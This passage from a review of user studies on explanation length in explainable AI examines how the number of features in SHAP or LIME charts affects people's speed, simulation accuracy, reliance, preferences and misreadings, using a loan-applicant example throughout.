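The applicant in the loan example has a similar problem. "Credit record" is easy to understand, but it hides the difference between missed payments, which the applicant can do something about, and a short credit history. The case for grouping is strongest when nobody would want to respond to the members separately, as with the pixels in a patch, the columns that code one occupation, or six versions of the same debt ratio. For groups like "credit record", a designer could keep some detail by naming the largest member next to the total, as in "credit record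 +0.38, including missed payments +0.18".

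## Experiments on how explanation size changes performance

Whether a loan officer does better with three features or eight depends partly on the officer's task. Researchers have measured how long people take to read an explanation, how well they can predict the model's output from it (simulation), how closely they follow the model's advice (reliance) and whether they correct the model's large mistakes. Adding a feature may improve one of these and worsen another.

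Most of the experiments showed people a whole transparent model or a set of rules rather than a list of LIME or SHAP attributions for one prediction. This matters for choosing K, the number of features to show, because a short list of attributions usually leaves something out, while a simple model can be shown in full even in a short display.

### A price model with two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total. They estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other also used the number of bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and distances from the subway and from a school. Some participants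 saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Others saw which features the model used but not their coefficients.

The researchers fitted the two-feature model first, kept its coefficients in the eight-feature model, and chose apartments for which the two models' predictions matched to the nearest $100,000. All participants saw all eight facts about every apartment, whichever model they had. Differences in behaviour between the groups therefore came from the presentation of the model, not its quality.

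The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four presentations and another 250 with no model. They practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. If m is the model's prediction, g is the participant's guess at it and u is the participant's own estimate, then

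simulation error = |m − g|

deviation = |m − u|

A small deviation is good when the model is roughly right, because the model was more accurate than most people, but bad when the model is far off.

### Simulation and reliance

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients had the smallest simulation errors. The gap between the best and worst groups was $129,000, for apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. The two-feature group's advantage is unsurprising, since predicting that model's output takes two multiplications and a sum. The eight-feature model takes eight multiplications, and one of its coefficients was confusing because it lowered the price for extra rooms. It did so because the model had already counted bedrooms and bathrooms.

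The group that saw eight coefficients simulated the model worse than the other three groups pooled together. The pooled groups include the two-feature group, which did well, so the comparison doesn't prove that seeing eight coefficients is worse than seeing none.

Reliance on the model changed much less. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predicted that people would follow a two-feature model with visible coefficients more closely than an eight-feature black box, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, the group with eight visible coefficients followed the model least. Its price estimates were also slightly less accurate, but the largest gap between any two groups was only about $16,000, or 1% of the average price. The presentation affected how well people predicted the model's output much more than how well they predicted prices. On ordinary apartments, people in every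 group would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

The simulation result is the best experimental evidence for short explanations, but it doesn't carry over directly to LIME or SHAP. The two-feature display in the apartment experiment described a model that used only two features, so the experiment captured the difficulty of using more features but not the error that comes from omitting them. Suppose the loan officer works out the applicant's estimated risk from a SHAP chart by starting at the average of 0.30 and adding the bars. Adding all eight bars without mistakes gives the correct 0.80, while adding only the top two gives 0.70. The shorter chart is better for this purpose only if the officer's mistakes in adding eight bars average more than 0.10.

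In the two-feature display, participants could see six facts about each apartment that the model ignored, and some may have trusted the model less for that reason. The researchers suggest that people might have viewed the model differently if they had known that the other six features wouldn't improve its accuracy.

### Correcting large mistakes

The researchers invented the last apartment in the test to exploit the model's high value for bathrooms. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The bathrooms added $1.05 million to the model's prediction, which came to $1.5 million and was clearly too high. People who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the model's price than people who saw a black box, even though the coefficients could have helped them notice the problem. People who saw the two-feature model and its coefficients gave an average estimate of $1.48 million.

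Another unusual apartment was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. How far participants deviated from the model did not differ significantly between the groups. However, participants given any model estimated the true price less accurately than those given none, and seeing the model's coefficients made their estimates worse.

In the second experiment, the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. The main results were the same. The third experiment measured reliance differently, by asking for an estimate before and after participants saw the model:

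weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the estimate before and u₂ the estimate after. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.1 million has a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Again, people relied on the two-feature model with visible coefficients about as much as on the eight-feature black box. But this time the groups with visible coefficients corrected the large mistakes as well as the others did.

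The researchers offered two reasons why the earlier finding had disappeared. Participants in the third experiment had priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, so they may have paid more attention to the odd layouts. They also had their own initial estimate in front of them when they made their final one. Participants in the first two experiments instead had their guess at the model's price, which was likely to be too high if they understood the model well.

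The fourth experiment tested whether inattention was the problem. It used only the two-feature model, dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction, and gave half the participants a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who saw it as a black box. With the warning, people corrected it more, with no significant difference between the two presentations.

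| Experiment | Participants | Main change in design | Did visible coefficients reduce correction of large mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing step; warning for half the participants | Yes without the warning, no significant effect with it |

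The researchers attribute these results to information overload, by which they mean that a crowded display draws attention away from the apartment, not that it exceeds working memory. But the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's mistakes, so the last experiment used only one feature count. Showing even two coefficients was enough to make people worse at correcting mistakes. For a loan officer who has to catch the model's errors, a warning that the applicant is unusual may therefore help more than removing bars from the chart.

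### Longer rules and new concepts

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) varied length more finely, using invented rules about aliens' food and medicines. One rule might define a new concept, such as "windy" for an alien who is coughing, and another might recommend fruit and grains for a windy alien on a weekend. Participants read the rules, some facts about the alien and a recommendation, then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines in one test and introduced one to five new concepts in another.

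Lage and colleagues, largely the same team, then ran a follow-up with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 1, 3 or 5 new concepts. They added a simulation task and a task in which participants decided whether changing one fact would affect whether the recommendation suited the alien. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan, food | Narayanan, medicine | Lage, food | Lage, medicine |
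|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

By these estimates, going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in the earlier study but only 8 to 9 seconds in the later one. The time added per line evidently varies, even for similar rules. In both studies, a new concept added more time than an extra line, probably because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply to the alien in question.

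A bar in a SHAP chart has something in common with both these concepts and the irrelevant lines. Like a concept, it contributes to the result, so a reader who wants the total can't skip it, though it doesn't need decoding. But a reader who only wants the main reason can ignore most of the other bars, as with the irrelevant lines.

Participants answered faster when a rule spelled out "checking the news or coughing" each time than when it used a name such as "windy" that they had to look up. Grouped features could slow readers in the same way. An applicant might have to check which columns "credit record" includes, and that could take longer than reading four separate bars. A loan officer who already knows what the name covers has nothing to look up, but the experiments didn't test familiar names.

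Accuracy changed less consistently than time. In Narayanan's study, accuracy tended to fall as the rules got longer, but after correction for 30 tests, the fall was significant only in the medicine version. If the reported figure is a change in probability, as its small p-value suggests, accuracy in that version fell by about 14 percentage points as the rules went from two lines to ten. It also rose significantly with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder material sometimes makes people think more carefully.

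Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, and both excluded people who failed the practice questions. In Lage's study, the exclusions left only 52 to 70 of the 150 people recruited for each experiment. Careful people who can do the task will probably spend longer on a hard question rather than get it wrong, so the results don't show that longer explanations are harmless for hurried or inexpert readers.

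In the test of length, the type of question affected response time more than eight extra lines did. Questions about a change in the facts took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, while the extra lines added 8 or 9 seconds. Questions about a change also produced more errors. An applicant asking what would have changed the decision has a harder task than one asking what the decision was based on, even with the same explanation.

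Size did affect accuracy in an earlier experiment on credit scoring. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues asked inexperienced users to answer questions from decision tables, decision trees and sets of rules. People answered larger versions more slowly, less accurately and with less confidence. They did better with tables than with trees or rules. All three formats represented whole models, and a larger version of a whole model may have more branches to search as well as more features.

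### Reading time per bar

Abdul and colleagues tried to calculate the load of a display from its parts. In their calibration study, 305 people each memorised one of 27 displays of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 features. The displays combined curved graphs, straight-line graphs and bars in different proportions. The formula for load is

load ∝ C + α·L + β·B

where C is the number of chunks in the curved graphs, L is the number of straight-line graphs and B is the number of bars. A curve has one chunk plus another for each change of direction, so one that rises, falls and rises again has three. Features left out of the display add no load. To find the weights, the researchers fitted a regression to the logarithm of reading time:

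log(time) = 0.039·C + 0.071·L + 0.048·B + other terms

The other terms include the participant's age and how accurately they recalled the charts. If the logarithm is natural, each extra bar increases reading time by about 5% (e^0.048 = 1.049). Going from four bars to eight adds 21%, and from four to twelve adds 47%. About 14 extra bars would double the time. A straight-line graph adds about 7%, and a whole curved graph, which had 3.4 chunks on average, adds about 14%, nearly as much as three bars.

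Dividing the equation's coefficients by 0.039, the coefficient for a chunk of a curve, gives weights of about 1.8 for a straight-line graph and 1.2 for a bar. The published weights are 1.83 and 0.69, but the second seems to compare a bar with a straight-line graph instead of with a chunk of a curve, since 0.048/0.071 is about 0.68. By the equation, a bar imposes about a third less load than a straight-line graph, while the published weights imply almost two-thirds less.

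The regression explains only 34% of the variation in log reading time, and some of that comes from age and recall. Most of the variation between readers is therefore unrelated to the number of bars or graphs. The participants were also unusually good with charts, since only 305 of the 1,318 people who attempted the study passed the screening.

The equation assumes a steady percentage increase, so it can't show whether there is a point at which a chart suddenly becomes too long. The study also tested only three numbers of features, too few to rule out such a point. The 5% figure applies to memorising a chart rather than consulting one.

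Abdul and colleagues compared three displays of a house-price model in a study with 398 people. The first showed a sparse linear model as bars, the second showed curved graphs, and the third, called COGAM, mixed the two.

| Display | Reading time | Recall from memory | Errors on what-if questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | Shorter | Better | Largest |
| COGAM | Shorter | Better | Intermediate |
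| Curved graphs | Longest | Worst | Smallest |

For the what-if questions, participants estimated how much the predicted price would change if one feature went from one value to another, and they could look at the display while answering. The curved graphs were the hardest to memorise but the most useful when visible. Some participants struggled with the multiplication that the bars required or with interpreting negative weights. The curves would therefore be the best choice for helping people work out answers, although bars or COGAM would be better for keeping reading time short.

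Participants' ratings of effort didn't differ between the displays. The average was 5.77 out of 7, and Abdul and colleagues suspect that people found all three demanding. The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of K alone, because the displays differed in how they presented each feature as well as in how much they showed.

### When a small attribution matters

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used explanations closer to those of LIME and SHAP. Each explanation listed a numerical attribution for each of an imaginary alien's measurements, such as glow or pulse rate. The researchers derived the attributions from mathematical functions they had designed, so they could control the properties of each list. A faithful list matched the function as closely as possible near that alien's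 measurements. A sparse list set some attributions to zero, and a robust one changed little between similar aliens. A fourth kind was both sparse and robust.

The researchers first simulated the study with small decision trees in place of people, then tested the simulation's predictions on real participants. Of the 287 people they recruited, 156 passed the comprehension checks. Each person used one kind of list for one task, with ten practice cases and 30 test cases. The groups were small, with a median of ten people.

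In one task, participants decided whether a doctor had relied on a forbidden measurement. Faithful lists worked better than each of the other three kinds. The forbidden measurement often had a small effect, with an attribution of about 0.05, so a sparse list could leave it out. One participant with a sparse list doubted its accuracy after noticing that it gave glow a value of zero even when the doctor had used glow.

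An auditor checking whether employment length is a proxy for age would have the same problem with a short chart of the loan example, because employment length ranks last and appears only at K = 8.

Another task was to predict whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. Robust lists worked better than sparse ones because the function had a general trend with small local ups and downs. An attribution that accurately described a local dip could point in the wrong direction for a larger change, and adding more features would not have fixed that.

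In the third task, participants predicted whether an alien was healthy. The function relied on few measurements at a time, so a list could be sparse without losing accuracy. In the simulation, sparse and faithful lists were equally good for a proxy that could use every attribution, but sparse ones were better for a proxy that could use only the two largest. The researchers tried to impose the same limit on participants by putting them under time pressure.

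The evidence from real people under time pressure is weak. Across all participants, none of the predicted differences was significant. Sparse lists beat faithful ones among the better-performing half of each group, but that half was only about five people, and Nofshin and colleagues selected it after seeing the results. They suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of short explanations. This is plausible, but their experiment was too small to establish it.

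### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has come closer to testing K directly, but the clearest example, *CoAX* (2026), used simulated people. It varied the number of attributes shown to models of human reasoning, which had to understand an AI's judgements of wine quality. Without an explanation, the simulated users gave fewer correct answers as the number of attributes grew. Showing each attribute's importance reduced this decline, and with attributions the number of correct answers rose.

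More attributes can help if the explanation also shows what each one contributed. This result comes from simulated users, who may be more patient than real ones, and it depends on how well the models capture human reasoning.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which participants were most accurate when explanations had no more than eight concepts, such as objects or textures in an image. The study recommended a strict maximum of 32. A concept can combine many pixels or patches, so eight concepts are more like eight groups of features than eight columns of a loan file.

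Other experiments changed the kind of explanation instead of its length. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan requests. Some had no AI, some had only the AI's prediction, and others also had one of several types of explanation. Feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than the other forms of AI assistance. If a list of features affects decisions so little, an experiment might need very many participants to detect the effect of lengthening the list from three features to five.

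*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) compared explanations of a scheduling decision that cited two people's preferences with ones that cited three or four. It asked participants which explanation they found easier to understand and would rather give to someone else, so it measured their opinions, not their performance.

People may also ignore some of the features they are shown. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested local explanations that highlighted the important data in red and green, described them in text or showed them in a bar chart. Participants often spent very little time on the explanations, and some clearly didn't look at them in detail. They still did well on the task. Researchers who compare three bars with eight therefore need to check how many bars people looked at, because someone who reads only the top two gets the same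 information from both charts.

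## What people understand and prefer in shorter and longer local explanations

Given a choice between explanations with three features and six, people usually prefer six. But people can prefer an explanation without understanding it, or feel that they understand it when they don't. Researchers therefore measure preference by offering choices, felt understanding by asking for ratings, and tested understanding by asking questions with right answers. Few of their studies changed only the number of features.

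### Choosing and rating short lists

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, used choice-based conjoint analysis, a marketing technique that works out how much people value each characteristic of a product from their choices between whole products. Here the products were explanations. Each question showed two explanations of the same decision that differed in length (three features or six), type (a counterfactual, which names changes that would have led to a different decision, or a ranking of features by importance) and specificity (specific features, such as a website the person had visited, or broad categories of website).

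The number of features always varied together with format and specificity, but the combinations changed from question to question, so the researchers could estimate the value of each characteristic separately.

In the first study, 216 people answered six questions about targeted advertisements and six about rejected loans. In the second, 960 people each answered six questions about one of four loan decisions. The estimated value of a characteristic is called its part-worth. The part-worths of three and six features add up to zero, so if six features have a part-worth of w, three have −w. For two explanations that are otherwise alike, the probability that a respondent with average preferences chooses the one with six features is

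P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2w))

The last column of the table applies this formula to the published part-worths.

| Decision explained | Respondents | Part-worth of six features | Probability of choosing six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted advertisement | 216 | 0.324 | 66% |
| Rejected loan (first study) | 216 | 0.461 | 72% |
| Approved laptop loan | 241 | 0.383 | 68% |
| Approved mortgage | 242 | 0.350 | 67% |
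| Rejected laptop loan | 233 | 0.034 | 52% |
| Rejected mortgage | 244 | 0.283 | 64% |

The preference for six features was statistically significant for every decision except rejected laptop loans. Scores on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly related to this preference, although Ramon and colleagues had thought that more deliberate thinkers might want more features.

The surveys compared only two numbers of features, so the preference could reverse at ten or twenty. Respondents also chose on behalf of an imaginary person, and someone who had really been denied a mortgage might choose differently. The estimates also assume that six features add as much value to a ranking as to a counterfactual, even though a ranking lists six separate reasons while a counterfactual requires all six features to change.

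Ratings from a credit-risk study suggest that the format makes a difference. In early 2024, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, in *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, showed 280 people explanations of a neural network's predictions. Some saw plain lists of the one, two or three most important features according to LIME, others saw counterfactuals, and others saw complex counterfactuals, which add an "even if" clause. Each person saw only one type but rated examples with different numbers of features.

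People rated plain lists as more understandable with each added feature. Their ratings hardly changed for counterfactuals and fell for complex counterfactuals. Plain lists are the closest of the three to a LIME or SHAP chart, although they didn't show attributions.

When Liedeker and colleagues also combined the ratings of all three types of explanation, about 35% of people thought one feature gave enough detail, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. Part of this increase may come from the type of explanation, because people were more likely to find complex counterfactuals detailed enough, and the detailed results include none with only one feature.

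The combined ratings of understandability peaked at two features, which the researchers call a "sweet spot", but plain lists did best with three. The percentages are hard to reconcile. More than 80% of people supposedly found explanations with two or three features understandable, yet the best combinations of type and number reached only about 75%. The direction of the results is more believable than their size. Because no explanation had more than three features, the results can't show when a list becomes too long.

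In all four scenarios of Ramon and colleagues' second study, people preferred specific features over broad categories more strongly than they preferred six features over three. A refused applicant might therefore rather read "missed payments" and "short credit history" than "credit record", even though grouping them makes the list shorter. For advertisements, though, people preferred the categories.

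### Soundness and completeness

The main evidence against the idea that showing fewer features is better comes from a small study of a music recommender, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013). The study distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully each part of it describes the system ("nothing but the truth"), from its completeness, which is how much of the system it describes ("the whole truth").

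Showing only the three largest of eight SHAP values makes a chart less complete but does not change those values. A LIME explanation with three features may also be less sound, because LIME recalculates their weights without the other features.

The recommender found 15 listeners with tastes similar to the participant's and looked up which artists they played. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, each listened to up to eight recommended songs and read one of four versions of the explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had recommended it.

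| Soundness | Completeness | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium | Medium | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| High | Low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low | High | A tree with one feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about the system from correct ones. People with the fullest version got three of the four highest scores, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium version to be the best compromise. Participants in the two high-completeness groups named more features that the system used (5.5 on average, versus 4.3 in the other groups) and fewer that it did not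 use (4.6 versus 6.3).

Completeness probably helped because the overview explained something that the song sheets could not. Someone can know that the system considered loudness and tempo without realising that it found the artist through other people's listening habits. Of the people who referred to the overview, half described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Extra information did not always help. All but one version showed how certain the system was about each song, but only two people mentioned it.

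People who received detailed explanations without an overview (high soundness but low completeness) had some of the lowest scores. One of them said that the song sheets might have been useful but that she was still trying to understand them.

In this study, the number of features in the song explanation depended on soundness, not completeness, and ranged from one in the simplest version to as many as seven in each tree of the fullest. The simplest version is therefore the closest to a chart with K = 1. People who saw it had the second-highest average understanding score and thought the explanations were well worth the effort, probably because of the overview. But they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant could not see why the sheets kept mentioning loudness but never energy.

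Each version had four or five participants, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The sessions also lasted up to two hours, much longer than an applicant is likely to spend on a letter about a loan. Because the number of features varied together with the kind of information, the study supports explaining how a system works more than it supports adding features to a chart. A loan applicant might find a sentence saying that the attributions start from the average applicant's risk more useful than the attribution for employment length.

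### What readers assume about missing features

Readers of a short explanation have to guess what it leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested how well people recognise the limits of an explanation. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them four types of explanation for models that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

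One type of explanation was a map showing how the prediction would change if two of the seven measurements varied and the rest stayed the same. The researchers chose the two at random from those that influenced the model, so the map did not indicate how important those two were. About 85% of participants correctly judged the statement about what the map showed, but many also accepted a statement that the two measurements were the most influential of the seven.

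Some people made the same mistake with counterfactuals that included two measurements. Only 39% recognised that a counterfactual did not show which measurements were most important. This was the best result for any of the unanswerable statements, and guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%.

Readers who see only the top three attributions would be right to assume that those features were the most important, but they might also wrongly assume that the others had no effect. Xuan and colleagues did not test the second assumption directly. They compared types of explanation, so the number of features varied along with the format, and nobody saw both a short and a full version of the same list. Their models were simple enough for the explanations to be perfectly faithful, so the misreadings did not come from errors in the explanations.

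Kulesza and colleagues found that every participant made a different mistake at some point, assuming that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although one of the sheets listed all its inputs. An applicant who reads three reasons for a refusal might conclude that income, which is unlisted, had no effect, or might suspect the lender of considering something that was not in the file. The two studies do not show which reaction is more likely.

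One possible remedy is to add a bar for the combined attributions of the features that the chart leaves out. In the loan example, however, the five smallest attributions sum to zero, so a single bar for "other features" would be empty and would strengthen the impression that those features had no effect. Two bars, one of +0.13 for the features that raised the risk and one of −0.13 for those that lowered it, would show their effects.

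A written warning may not be enough to prevent misreading. Many people misread the two-measurement map even though its description said that the other measurements stayed the same. Xuan and colleagues doubt that designers can list everything an explanation leaves out, and suggest combining explanations so that each covers what the others omit. A top-three chart is an easier case, because the designer knows which features are missing and could at least name them.

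### Whether the features are informative

A longer list is useful only if the extra features tell people something. In Dinu, Bigham and Kolter's *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), 796 people judged which model in each of several pairs would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. The charts showed from 1 to 19 features, always as horizontal bars in the same style, so this study comes closest of those in this section to testing K alone.

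One model in each pair was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The researchers tested both on New York listings, where the New York model was more accurate. Some participants saw SHAP attributions, and others saw the weights of either a ridge or a lasso linear model. A control group saw random numbers presented as attributions, which the researchers called a placebo explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

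| Explanation | 19 numerical features | Eight more features added | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features affected people's choices. The estimated effect was 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. This interval does not rule out a sizeable effect. If the estimate is for each added feature, then at the top of the interval, going from one feature to 19 would raise the log-odds by 18 × 0.06 = 1.08, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 75%. At the bottom of the interval, the same change would lower it to 37%.

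People also seem to have learned little from most of the charts. They did about as well with a placebo chart of random numbers as with real weights from the linear models, and only SHAP with the added features was well ahead of the placebo. The researchers suspect that people with the placebo chose the model with the lower error on the example in front of them. With the added features, that would have given the right answer in six cases out of ten. The length of the chart would hardly matter to people who chose this way, because they would be ignoring the chart.

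Dinu and colleagues contrast their result with that of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people could simulate a model more accurately when it had fewer features. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Each extra feature adds a step when people calculate a model's output, but people judging whether a model is any good can skip most of the features and might learn a lot from one that looks out of place.

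In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) studied much longer lists. They used concept bottleneck models, which identify named concepts in an image, such as a bird's wing colour, and then classify the image from those concepts. Because the concepts are part of the model, the explanation is not post hoc. Each of 50 participants saw the concepts a model had used for 30 images, up to 70 per image, and judged whether the model had classified the bird correctly. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right), and the researchers used the average to measure trust.

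Across eight models, trust correlated strongly (0.94) with precision, the share of listed concepts that were present in the image. The correlation between trust and sparsity, the share of available concepts that the model left out, was weaker (0.63) and not statistically significant. People may therefore care more about whether the listed concepts are right than about how many there are.

However, the study did not vary the number of concepts alone, and number and precision can change together. For a picture of a cactus wren, one model in the paper used 12 concepts, six of them correct, while another used 27, two of them correct. A short list can also be mostly incorrect. Another model used an average of about six concepts per bird, and fewer than one in five were correct.

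The paper's main measure, also called Clarity, combines sparsity, precision and the model's accuracy. It correlated with trust at 0.97, and sparsity added nothing once the researchers accounted for Clarity. This is only weak evidence that length is unimportant, because Clarity already includes sparsity and the researchers compared only eight models. Panousis and Marcos capped the lists at 70 to avoid overwhelming people but did not test whether 70 was too many. That cap is more than double the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended.

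### Preference, felt understanding and knowledge

People may also accept an AI's recommendation without understanding the explanation any better. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) gave people written explanations in Japanese for routes recommended by an AI. People accepted more recommendations when the explanations were 300 or 1,000 characters long than when they were 50. Acceptance did not differ between 100 characters (roughly 50 words in English), 300 and 1,000. Length did not affect trust ratings.

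This experiment measured the length of the text, not the number of features. A hundred characters could describe one reason in detail or list several features. Choosing a route also depends partly on taste, so accepting a recommendation does not show that someone understood the reasons for it.

People sometimes prefer shorter explanations. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that people preferred summaries because summaries felt comfortable, though it studied explanations of a model's training data, not feature attributions. Detailed explanations presented all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries did, so people who preferred summaries may not have lost much. The paper still warns that "ease of use does not mean adequacy".

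Preference and understanding can differ partly because choosing an explanation takes less effort than using it. A survey respondent can choose six features over three because six look more thorough, without having to remember or interpret them, but a loan officer has to use all six. This may help explain why people chose longer explanations in Ramon and colleagues' surveys, although longer rules took people more time in Lage and colleagues' experiments.

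People who feel they understand an explanation can also draw conclusions it doesn't support. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people gave the highest ratings for ease to the map and to a chart of each feature's overall importance. They did best on questions about what these two explanations showed, but were also especially likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. For the importance chart, people who drew such a conclusion were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell. The difference in confidence was not significant for the map or the counterfactual.

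People also struggle to judge whether an explanation is complete. Kulesza and colleagues asked participants to rate separately how accurate the explanations were and whether they included everything important. The two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale, even for versions that were strong on one quality and weak on the other. People whose song sheets had only one feature rated the explanations as incomplete, although their version covered more of the system than two of the others. They may have noticed a problem without being able to identify it.

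An applicant who sees only the three largest attributions is even worse off, because the chart doesn't show that income lowered the risk. The applicant could still rate the chart as clear, satisfying and complete. Surveys are therefore a poor way to judge whether an explanation is adequate. They are better at showing whether people feel they were given enough reasons, which matters to a lender that wants applicants to read its letters and accept that the process was fair.

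To measure both understanding and preference, researchers could show one group the top three attributions and another group all eight, in the same format, and ask everyone to rate the chart. They could then ask whether the applicant's income, which is missing from the shorter chart, raised the estimated risk, lowered it or had no effect, with "cannot tell" as a fourth option. For the group with three features, "cannot tell" would be the right answer, and the share who chose "no effect" would show how often readers assume a missing feature is irrelevant.

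## Letting users ask for more features

A designer who can't settle on one K could start with a short explanation and let users open the rest. The loan officer might see debt ratio, missed payments and short credit history, with a button that reveals the other five features. Interface designers call this progressive disclosure. It lets an applicant stop at three features while an auditor looks at all eight. But it helps only if people open the extra features when they need them, and most of the relevant experiments tested something slightly different.

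### Starting simple

*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied a program that rated how positive or negative a text was as the user typed it. One version showed a single gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating, much like a local explanation with no limit on the number of features. Both versions used the same linear model, which was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

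In the first study, 100 people tried both versions. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined the simple ideas they had formed about how the program worked. After a second study, Springer and Whittaker recommended showing simplified feedback first, partly because it hides possible errors while users are still learning how the system works. This may help beginners, but a loan officer who has to catch the model's mistakes needs to see them.

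*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) also recommends layers of detail, for users who are tired or short of time. It reports that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". This is a good reason to put the main point first, but it also suggests that many users would never reach a second layer.

### A base explanation and its exceptions

In *Incremental XAI*, the software decides when to add detail. Users first learn a simple explanation that covers typical cases, then a few adjustments for unusual ones. The main example is a random forest that predicts house prices in King County, USA. A linear surrogate explains its predictions using four features: bathrooms, living area, grade and age. The surrogate multiplies each feature's value by a weight in dollars, adds the results and applies a fixed adjustment.

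The method has three steps:

1. The software tries dividing the houses into two groups at different values of each feature. It fits a linear surrogate to each group and keeps the division with the lowest total error, which for these data is at 2,500 square feet.
2. It treats the larger group, here the smaller houses, as typical. The weights for this group are the base explanation.
3. For the other group, it adds an increment to each base weight and tries to keep as many increments as possible at zero.

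The software fits the base weights and the increments together by minimising

Σ (surrogate's estimate − model's prediction)² + λ · Σ |increment|

The second term is a lasso penalty, like the one LIME uses to select features. Here it limits the differences between the two groups instead of the number of features. A higher λ leaves users with fewer exceptions to learn but makes the surrogate less faithful.

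In the paper's example, living area has a base weight of $95,000 per thousand square feet and an increment of $120,000. For a house of 3,000 square feet, living area contributes 3 × ($95,000 + $120,000) = $645,000 to the estimate. Someone who already knows the base weight only has to learn the increment for that feature.

The next table compares this method with three alternatives. The last two columns give the average gap between the surrogate's estimate and the model's prediction.

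| Explanation | Weights to learn | All houses | Larger houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | One set for every house | $68,400 | $107,000 |
| Separate groups | Two independent sets | $48,500 | $85,100 |
| Incremental | One set plus increments | $53,800 | $87,700 |
| Local (LIME) | A new set for each house | $32,400 | $47,000 |

The penalty makes the incremental explanation slightly less faithful than two independent sets. LIME is the most faithful, but what a user learns from one house may not apply to the next.

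### Learning the exceptions

Fourteen students tried the explanations in a preliminary study. Some expected the increments to be easier to remember than two separate sets of weights, but one found the extra addition time-consuming.

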